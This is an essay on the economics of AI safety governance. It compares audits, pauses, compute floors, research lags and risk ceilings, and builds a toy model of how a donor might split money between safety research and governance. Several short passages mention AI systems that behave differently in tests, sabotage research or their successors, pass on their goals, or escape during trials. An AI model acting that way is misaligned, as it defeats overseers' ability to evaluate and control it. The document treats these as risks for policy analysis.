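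Experience with factories suggests that auditors may report falsely when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that a regulator can reduce the problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under these rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. A state could assign and pay AI auditors the same way at little extra cost. Checking their measurements would be harder, because repeating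 a test on a model requires access to the model.

As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps exclude frauds, but the audited company would still choose and pay its auditor. Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they pay when something goes wrong. But Trout cites critics who found that some insurers encouraged customers to hide information to avoid liability.

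Another objection to audits is that outsiders may leak secrets. An auditor who learns how a developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and a state office that stores full audit reports is a target for foreign spies. Suppose audits reduce cumulative hazard by 0.03, and a leak would add 0.08 by ending the development period a month earlier. Audits would then do more harm than good only if the chance of a leak exceeded 37.5 percent. Vetting outsiders carefully and letting them read files only on the company's premises should keep the chance well below that, though both make audits slower.

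The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to the current laws than to AI rules in general. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. But Illinois requires yearly audits only for developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model above the computing threshold. A $5 million audit would cost such a developer less than 1 percent of its revenue.

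Under the exemption, a developer with 100 million dollars in revenue could release a dangerous open-weight model without an audit. A full audit might ruin a developer that size, but a short incident report would cost it very little, so lawmakers could require reports from far more developers than they require audits from.

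## Which instrument suits which failure?

Different failures call for different instruments. A duty to report incidents, for example, gives a regulator more information about developers, but it doesn't slow a race between them or ensure that anyone could pay for the damage from a disaster. Every instrument also depends on someone being able to observe the relevant facts.

| Failure | Instrument | What someone must observe | How it can fail |
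|---|---|---|---|
| Developers do not pay for ordinary harm | Tax or liability | The metered activity, or the damage afterwards | The damage exceeds what the firm owns |
| Developers do not pay for catastrophic risk | Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | Assessors can only estimate it, and companies press them for low figures |
| Others use safety findings without paying | Public or charitable funding | Whether the work is safety research | Developers relabel work they would have done anyway |
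| Safety findings speed up capability | Careful choice of projects | Who gains from the results | Nobody can take back a published result |
| Customers do not notice a safeguard | A permanent rule | Whether the safeguard is switched on | Users strip it out of open-weight models |
| Rewards depend on rank | A common rule on speed | How each developer divides its computing | Developers disguise capability research |
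| A rival country keeps going | A joint pause | Data centres in both countries | One side continues in secret |
| Developers know more than regulators | Audits and embedded evaluators | Files, logs and staff inside the company | The company picks its auditor, or the model behaves differently in tests |

Most of these instruments are limits and rules, where a climate economist would reach for a price.

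### When a limit is safer than a price

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains the choice between a tax and a limit for a regulator who does not know exactly what it costs firms to cut back. A tax fixes what firms pay for each unit and lets them choose the quantity, while a limit fixes the quantity, whatever it costs them. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result with either.

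Suppose a developer values its first unit of computing at about 100 dollars and each further unit at 1 dollar less. The regulator may be wrong about these values by 10 dollars in either direction. At 50 units, one more unit does 50 dollars of harm, so the regulator can either tax each unit at 50 dollars or limit the developer to 50 units. Under the limit, the developer always uses 50. Under the tax, it uses 60 if computing is worth more to it than the regulator thought and 40 if it is worth less. Compared with the best possible choice, society loses:

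| Rise in harm with each further unit | Loss under the tax | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 2.50 dollars | 40 dollars |
| 4 dollars | 160 dollars | 10 dollars |

In general, the tax does better than the limit by

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error (100 in the example), c the rate at which further units lose value to the developer (1 dollar), and b the rate at which the harm from further units rises. If b is greater than c, the result is negative and the limit is safer.

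Uncertainty about the harm itself usually doesn't affect this comparison, because it affects the tax and the limit equally. A regulator who chooses a limit still needs some idea of the danger to set it.

Climate economists mostly prefer a price on carbon dioxide because the gas builds up over decades, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm done by the next tonne. The risk from AI could rise much faster. In the scenario that Gan (2026) uses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month within 18 months. If it stayed at the final level, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70 percent. A tax set slightly too low could let developers reach such hazard levels, so Weitzman's test favours a limit.

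But the harm from delay may also rise suddenly. If a rival country needs a year to catch up, the thirteenth month of delay could do far more harm than the twelfth. A government might therefore want a limit it can loosen.

### Four ways to set the pace

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for domestic rules.

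The simplest instrument is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could still prepare data for later training, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group regards a pause as a stopgap.

Compute floors would instead set minimum shares, for example 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. To avoid disputes about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might keep the company's best code out of their experiments, which would make the results less relevant to real systems. The group would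 start with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

A lag on research models would let companies use a model in AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or pass its goals to its successor. The lag would also slow development more when AI is improving faster, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

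The group would prefer a risk ceiling, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would each estimate a company's risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The group based the 1 percent figure on what it thought the US could achieve while staying ahead of China, not on a valuation of the harm. Converted to an hourly rate, that ceiling is about 14,000 times as high as the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

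A ceiling on risk rewards any precaution that lowers the risk, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor, whereas the other options only reward going slower. But it also depends the most on assessors' judgment. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to pay for alignment research that will only matter years later.

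The group would start with a pause, then move to either floors or a lag, and add a ceiling when assessors were ready. It is confident that strong measures would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. If China sped up, the US could relax the ceiling.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Besides embedded evaluators, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support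 where the law hinders such agreements. Governments would then try to coordinate globally.

In November Dario Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful work can make the risks very small. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how much safety researchers can learn in that time.

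### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan shows how much hangs on that question. His regulator makes two promises: the hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline is there because a rival could catch up in about a year. The hazard in a given month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the hazard from running the current model, k the hazard from each step to a stronger one, v the speed of progress, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.693 added to S halves the hazard.

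If researchers had learned nothing about safety, just running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling for all three developers together is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings.

The fastest way to learn is to put all computing into safety research. Because returns diminish, this produces only 2.74 times as much knowledge as the usual 5 percent share, so one halving takes 2.9 months and the 5.8 halvings take about 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline adds 12.

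That seems comfortable, but the 2.9 months per halving depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take twice as long:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Shortest time needed | Do the promises fit into 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 75% | 22.9 months | Possibly |
| 57% | 30 months | Only if the developer does nothing but safety research |
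| 50% | 34.4 months | No |

If productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed level, the regulator has to break one of the promises. Pausing, slowing or reordering the research doesn't help, because the knowledge has to exist before the final model runs.

Productivity at 0.57 of the assumed level isn't enough in practice, because a developer that spends all its computing on safety never builds the final model. Gan's plan therefore includes development. The developer does only safety research for 12 months, while its stock of computing quadruples. It then follows the normal 18-month development path, which now takes an eighth of its computing instead of half, and spends the rest on safety. With this plan, the developer can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

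Customers would get nothing for those 30 months. Measured over five years, they would lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because most of that value comes later, when computing is far more plentiful. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose when the promises are kept, and a donor could pay to gather that evidence.

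The plan also relies on early safety lessons still working for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge had become useless by then, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

Keeping the hazard below the ceiling does not guarantee a low risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan carries much less risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

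These figures all rest on judgments from a scenario. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example", along with a guess that a good risk ceiling could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. The 0.57 is a fraction of that result, so it also depends on the guess. The method would be useful with better inputs. A regulator needs to know how far the hazard must fall, how fast researchers can learn and how long the country can wait.

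### What gives way if safety research disappoints

If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling keeps the hazard fixed but lengthens the delay. In Gan's scenario, the delay would be 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. No government worried about a rival one year behind would wait that long. Under compute floors, a pause or a lag, lower productivity increases the risk instead of the delay.

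If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a lag would raise it by 16.8, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the first model is fairly safe to live with and the compute that accumulates during the pause lets the developer pass through the dangerous levels more quickly afterward. Gan assumes that moving faster doesn't make any single step more dangerous. If it did, the pause could raise the risk.

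Gan also tested the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, setting each rule to use about a year of delay:

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | Between −15 and −71 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | Between −21 and −68 |
| Risk ceiling | Between +24 and −74 |
| Lag on research models | Between +12 and −36 |

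The ceiling does best in the most favourable case, but a regulator who can't tell which assumption is right has good reason to prefer floors or a pause with safety research.

The AI Futures Project objects that compute floors add most of their extra time while AI is still weak, whereas time is more useful near the end, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. This could be right if early research is slow and soon out of date. In Gan's calibration, a 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If safety research instead became three times as productive during development, and half of early knowledge was useless by the end, the best time to start would be about nine months in. The risk would then be 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate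 pause. Even under these assumptions, waiting for better research tools lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and a government that waits may act too late.

### Rules that change as people learn

In Gan's model, the regulator chooses a rule once and keeps it. Other economists have studied what to do when society learns about a danger over time.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if society learns about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. Faster improvement can even be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage it might do grows along with its productivity. But Gans (2025) finds that when people learn about a technology's harms by using it, they generally have a reason to adopt it faster.

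An invented example shows why the source of the knowledge matters. A technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If the whole economy uses it for a year, it yields a gain of 100 billion dollars if it is safe and a loss of 1 trillion if it is not, which is an expected loss of 120 billion. If laboratory research will settle the question within a year, it's best to wait. If only use can settle it, we learn nothing by waiting. Using the technology in a tenth of the economy would cost 12 billion on average in the first year. The whole economy could then adopt it if it proved safe, for an expected gain of 80 billion in every later year.

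A small trial, like a beta test, does little harm only if harm is proportional to use, which isn't true of an AI system that could escape during the trial. For catastrophic risks, the case for gradual adoption is therefore stronger when researchers can learn from weaker models or from tests in isolated environments.

Gans also considers research that could follow two paths, one of which may turn out to be harmful. He finds that making developers liable afterwards usually works better than restricting a path in advance, because liability is imposed once everyone knows which path was harmful. This advice suits only AI products whose developers could pay for the damage.

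Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know whether a developer learns about the danger by building the technology or by waiting. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that changes with what people learn. Such a limit would suit Gan's problem too, since a regulator could start strictly and relax the limit if safety research went well. But if the research went badly, the regulator would have to slow development further just as the rival caught up. The developer would also have a reason to report good news if it were the regulator's main source of information about the research.

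### Who should give up the computing?

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a larger share of computing for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. He starts with a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The regulator may reduce the services customers would otherwise have received over 18 months by no more than 11.5 percent.

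If customers give up a constant share, the developer can raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of its computing, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. For the same sacrifice by customers, the risk falls to 51 percent if safety research instead starts at more than a third of all computing and returns to 5 percent by the time models are halfway to the final level. Customers lose little by giving up early computing because there is little of it and the models are still weak, while early safety knowledge protects every later model. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the same approach would reduce it to 14 percent.

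Taking the computing from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, because it slows development. In Gan's calibration, each percentage point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, and delays the end of development by about three days. But customers then wait longer, both for better models and for the computing that capability research will no longer need when development ends.

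The cheaper source therefore depends on how much of the released computing customers could use. Gan finds that the two sources are equally good if customers get 63.5 percent of computing after development ends:

| Customers' share after development ends | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if capability research pays | Better source |
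|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Either |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast extra computing loses its value to customers. It falls to 43 percent if the value declines more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises to 240 percent if it declines faster. A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research is the better source no matter how much customers could use. The same is true if the developer spends more than about 64 percent of its computing on capability research, because a small cut then causes little delay.

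Anthropic may be such a developer. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, based on its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent. But the company says that customers have usually wanted more computing than it had, which makes it hard to argue that they should give up more.

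In Gan's main calibration, it matters more when the regulator takes computing than where it takes it from. If customers give up computing early, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Slowing research adds a large reduction only when the regulator is allowed to take much more computing from customers.

### When safety work also builds capability

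A regulator would have to choose the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan therefore models safety research in 13 ways and looks for the constant shares with the smallest worst-case shortfall from an informed choice. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the resulting risk is at most 0.15 percentage points above what an informed regulator would achieve with the same kind of rule.

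Capability spillovers are a bigger problem, and would raise the largest gap to 5.9 points if customers could use all the released computing. When safety work also makes models more capable, development finishes sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have used the saving to buy more safety research. Finding out in advance whether there is a spillover would close this gap, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

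A regulator has to know how productive safety research is before promising a ceiling, because that determines whether the ceiling can be met. Knowing about spillovers is more important for dividing computing sensibly. A donor who expects governments to choose compute floors should therefore fund measurements of how much safety work speeds up AI development.

Even a good choice among the available rules can leave a very high risk of catastrophe. In the version of the model that combines weak safety research, knowledge that becomes outdated and a capability spillover, the risk is 98 percent under the chosen shares.

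### What became of earlier pledges

Companies have promised computing power for safety before. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

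Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would soon have covered only a small share of the company's computing, because it applied to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and to nothing acquired later. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it has 16 times as much after two years, and a fifth of the original amount is 1.25 percent of the new total.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). The White House Accord sets no share for safety research. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. That estimate relied on rough labels, because the company manages its computing as a single pool and doesn't plan it by type of work.

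A law on compute floors would have to avoid these weaknesses. It could define the safety share as a percentage of all the computing a developer uses each quarter, and require the developer to label its work as it goes, so that an auditor could check the labels against the projects.

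## A corrected model for splitting research and governance effort

A donor cannot pass such a law, but can pay people to draft it and train its auditors, or fund safety research. The value of each depends on the other, because a safety method does little good if developers ignore it, and an auditor has little to check if nobody has invented good methods. The small model below combines these effects to show how the split depends on the donor's beliefs. This illustrative model does not come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented rather than fitted to data.

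### The formula

Let R be the share of the budget that goes to research and G the share that goes to governance, so that R + G = 1. Cumulative hazard is

H = H0 × [1 − q(1 − e^(−aR))] × e^(sR(1−G)) × e^(−gG)

q = q0 + (1 − q0)G

H0 is the hazard if nobody spends the budget at all. Here it is 1.386, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

The square bracket contains the benefit of research, and a is research productivity. Research has diminishing returns. If a is 2 and developers use everything researchers find, spending half the budget on research removes 63 percent of the hazard, and spending all of it removes 86 percent. But developers use only a share q of the methods. Without any pressure, q equals q0. Governance raises q steadily, to 100 percent if it gets the whole budget.

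The next factor, e^(sR(1−G)), represents the hazard that capability spillover adds, as in the break-even condition for single projects, where s is the strength of the spillover. Governance reduces this spillover by slowing developers. The last factor, e^(−gG), represents how much rules reduce the hazard without any new research, for example by stopping a dangerous release.

Suppose a is 2, q0 is 0.4, and s and g are both 0.3. With an even split, research would remove 63 percent of the hazard if developers used all of it, but they use only 70 percent. Research therefore removes 44 percent and leaves 56 percent. The spillover multiplies the remaining hazard by 1.08, and rules multiply it by 0.86. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.717, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

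### Three sets of beliefs

Donors who disagree about the split may simply hold different beliefs about these four numbers:

| | Reluctant developers | Willing developers | Weak research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity, a | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Methods used without governance, q0 | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Capability spillover, s | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Direct effect of rules, g | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

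The probability of catastrophe is then:

| Share spent on research | Reluctant developers | Willing developers | Weak research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 73% | 64% |
| 25% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| 40% | 51% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 51% | 42% | 69% |
| 75% | 58% | 32% | 74% |
| 100% | 71% | 26% | 81% |

When developers are reluctant, spending everything on research lowers the risk by only four percentage points. Developers ignore most of the results, and the spillover cancels much of the benefit from the rest. The best split puts about 42 percent into research, but it is barely better than an even split.

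Willing developers adopt nearly all research findings without being required to, and rules achieve little beyond adoption, so the whole budget should go to research. If research is weak, however, the whole budget should go to governance. Spending it all on research would then be worse than spending nothing, because the spillover would add more hazard than the research removes.

Research should get some of the money if a is greater than g, and none otherwise. When nearly all the money goes to governance, developers use every method and the spillover is negligible. Moving the first dollar to research then lowers the hazard in proportion to a, but raises it in proportion to g because less money goes to rules. In the weak-research case a and g are equal, so research should get nothing, but a donor who put 10 percent into it anyway would raise the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

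### Complements and substitutes

Two kinds of effort are complements if each achieves more when the other is present, and substitutes if each achieves less. To see which applies, suppose a donor first spends half the budget on one kind of effort and saves the rest, then spends the other half. The last row of the table adds a world where developers already use every safety method, research has no spillover, and rules are very strong (g = 3).

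| | Half on research, rest saved | Half on governance, rest saved | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant developers | 70% | 70% | 51% |
| Willing developers | 45% | 74% | 42% |
| Weak research | 78% | 70% | 69% |
| Strong rules | 40% | 27% | 11% |

With reluctant developers, research or governance alone lowers the risk by about 5 points, but together they lower it by 24. They are strong complements because governance gets developers to use the research and limits its spillover. Weak research raises the risk by 3 points without governance but lowers it by 1 point with governance.

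Under strong rules, research and governance are substitutes. Research lowers the risk by 35 points without the rules but by only 16 points with them, because the rules leave less risk to remove. Similarly, in Gan's racing model, better safety research helped much less once developers followed a common rule on speed.

A donor can therefore consider what each governance measure does. A rule that makes developers adopt safety methods increases the value of research, while a rule that stops dangerous development altogether may reduce it.

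### How exact does the split have to be?

When developers are reluctant, any research share from 30 to 55 percent keeps the risk within 1.4 points of the minimum. At the best split, the last dollar spent on research reduces risk by as much as the last dollar spent on governance, so moving a few dollars from one to the other changes almost nothing. The added risk grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best split.

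A donor could lose much more by holding the wrong beliefs. Suppose a donor believes developers are reluctant and spends 40 percent on research. The next table changes one assumption at a time and compares that split with the best one.

| What is true instead | Best share for research | Percentage points lost by staying at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use 90% of methods without governance | 92% | 9.8 |
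| Developers use 10% of methods without governance | 32% | 0.6 |
| Research productivity is 0.3 | 0% | 2.9 |
| Research productivity is 4 | 38% | 0.1 |
| No capability spillover | 48% | 0.4 |
| Capability spillover of 1 | 32% | 0.7 |
| Direct effect of rules is 0.05 | 47% | 0.4 |
| Direct effect of rules is 1 | 26% | 1.3 |

Over these ranges, voluntary adoption is the unknown to study first, and it is also one of the easier ones to measure. Researchers could list the most promising safety methods of recent years and find out which developers use each one, though developers would have to share some internal records.

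Doubling research productivity from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 51 to 38 percent but hardly changes the best share for research. A donor mainly needs to know whether productivity is so low that research should get no money. The direct effect of rules would rank higher on the list if it could be far larger than in the table. At g = 3, the whole budget should go to governance, and keeping 40 percent in research would raise the risk by more than six points.

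### When the climate advice returns

The formula reproduces the factory example if research has no capability spillover and developers adopt nothing unless governance makes them (s = 0 and q0 = 0). Safety researchers are then like the inventor who had no customers until the government taxed pollution. With a = 2 and g = 0.3, spending everything on research leaves the risk unchanged at 75 percent. Spending everything on governance lowers it to 64 percent, and the best mix, about one third research, lowers it to 54 percent. Stavins' advice that both instruments are necessary holds here, as does the climate economists' view that the price matters more.

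If developers instead use every method without being told to (q0 = 1), and there is still no spillover, the formula shrinks to

H = H0 × e^(−aR − gG)

Each remedy now cuts the hazard by its own percentage, regardless of the other. Regulators and research funders could work separately, much as climate economists assign one instrument to each failure. But a donor with a fixed budget should spend all of it on research if a is greater than g, and all of it on governance if g is greater.

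Governments that tax carbon don't face this choice in the same way, because the tax brings in money that can pay for research. Gan points out that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If developers are reluctant, doubling the budget and still splitting it evenly would lower the risk from 51 to 13 percent, far more than any change in the split could.

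### When governance does harm

A bad rule can increase the hazard, which makes g negative. In Gan's two-country model, a risk ceiling in the leading country raised total risk from 80 to 97 percent because the follower caught up. This increase multiplies cumulative hazard by about 2.2. If a donor's whole budget went into winning such a rule, g would be about −0.8.

With reluctant developers, the best response to a negative g is to shift money to research, but not all of it:

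| Direct effect of rules, g | Best share for research | Risk at the best split | Risk if all the money goes to governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 51% | 64% |
| −0.3 | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| −0.8 | 74% | 68% | 95% |

Governance keeps a share of the budget because the formula assumes that even harmful rules spread safety methods and restrain the spillover. That assumption is generous, since a badly designed ceiling might do neither, and then governance should get nothing. If research is also weak and g is −0.3, the donor should keep the money, because every split leaves the risk at 79 percent or more, while spending nothing would leave it at 75 percent.

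Rules can also backfire within a single country. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 dollars, which they split equally, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. These figures are invented, but the structure comes from the simplest version of the model.

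| Minimum safety required | Added by the developer | Added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the final product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer's system, 1.2 for the final product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the middle row, the developer stops paying for safety because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference, and the product ends up less safe than it would be without any rule. Requirements on both companies make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can count on the other to do its part. A donor could support the two-part law and oppose the weaker one, even though both count as governance.

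It isn't clear how common this effect is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not find it in a similar model, and attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and partly to their leaving out competition between the specialist companies. Neither model was built for catastrophes, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explicitly excludes them, though it also finds that very strict rules might drive a developer out of the market.

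*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to govern it. It argues that some policies can reduce risk without slowing innovation much. In the model, this approach would be one way to avoid bad rules and keep g from turning negative, but in Gan's 18-month scenario a government might not have long to learn.

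### What other models divide

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the closest published model. A single donor divides money each year between research and "influence", which covers both laws and personal contacts with developers. Any money left over earns interest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

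With the values Cook and Corlouer consider most likely, research and influence each get roughly half of the spending, whether AGI arrives around 2030, 2040 or 2050 and however hard the problem is. If research and influence can replace each other perfectly, almost everything goes to research, because it is cheaper. If they replace each other very poorly, the donor should spend quickly on influence, which started out scarcer. Increasing the budget tenfold raises the model's measure of success from 0.32 to 0.67, so in this model too, a donor gains a lot from more money.

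The agreement on an even split is weak evidence, because both models rest on guesses. Cook and Corlouer's model also leaves out the two effects that matter most for governance here, which are that research can speed up AI and that influence can delay it. One reader found errors, including a result that changed with the unit of money, and he thought they made the quantitative results unreliable. Cook replied that the main results did not depend on that part.

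Other models divide something different, so their results do not translate directly into a donor's budget:

| Model | What someone divides | Who divides it | What policy can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | Money, between research and influence | One donor | The chance that AGI goes well |
| Jensen and colleagues | Computing, between safety and performance | Racing developers | The price of computing |
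| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources, between speed and safety | Racing firms | The number of firms and their resources |
| Gan | Computing, among capability research, safety research and customers | A regulator | The shares themselves |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety work on one product | A developer and a specialist | Minimum safety for either or both |

The recommended split between research and governance depends partly on which policies a model includes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies AI risk and economic growth, and calls for immediate, substantial increases in spending on safety and alignment research, but it doesn't include a separate governance effort that could compete for the money. Fudenberg and Koh's work strengthens the case for governance. In one version of their two-firm model, the hazard rises in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety research.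 Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains a possible outcome. Better research reduces what a firm gives up by holding back, but each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by Han and others that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes can hold back useful innovation. A donor who worries about overregulation therefore has one more reason to keep some money in research.

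### What the formula leaves out

The first few experts who advise a legislature probably matter more than the hundredth, but the formula assumes that every dollar spent on governance achieves the same amount. If the effects of governance instead grow with the square root of its funding, a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as all of it. With reluctant developers, the best share for research then rises from 42 to about 56 percent. An even split is still only about 0.3 percentage points worse than the best result, so uncertainty about returns gives a donor little reason to move far from an even split. Cook and Corlouer assume that returns diminish faster for influence than for research. In their model, doubling yearly spending adds 15 percent to the growth of influence and 23 percent to the growth of research.

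The formula also has only one period, so the donor cannot save money, pay for research first or wait for a political opening. Cook and Corlouer assume that influence loses half its value in under three years, while research lasts much longer. If that is right, a donor might pay for research early and governance later, unless laws take so long to pass that lobbying has to start early too. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the value of knowing when AGI will arrive. A donor who was nearly certain of a medium wait, but learns that AGI will arrive soon and adjusts the schedule, does 40 percent better by the model's measure. Learning the opposite improves the result by 20 percent.

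Slowing technology does not always make the world safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if a dangerous technology already exists, further progress can produce protection against it. Progress also makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. A rule that only slows development could therefore have a negative g for this reason too.

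The formula counts only catastrophe, but if AI could cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his calculations, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, but he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A donor who agreed would put less money into rules that slow all AI development and more into making that final pause work. A donor who also gave great weight to future generations would accept much longer delays.

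The model also leaves out politics. The same money might achieve nothing one year and change a law the next, after an accident. Safety research can itself affect political conditions. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that visible failures lead companies and governments to spend more on safety. If donors pay for work that prevents these early warnings, they may only replace spending that the warnings would have caused. The post exempts ambitious alignment research and work on verifying treaties, because neither does much to hide the warnings.

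Developers and their customers can also cut back on safety work when somebody else pays for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the companies that adapt an AI system often add safety training. As long as they do, a subsidy for the original developer doesn't make the final product safer, because the adapting companies reduce their own safety work by the same amount. Subsidizing the adapting companies does make it safer. Before funding a project, a donor could ask who would otherwise pay for it and what they would do with the money they saved.

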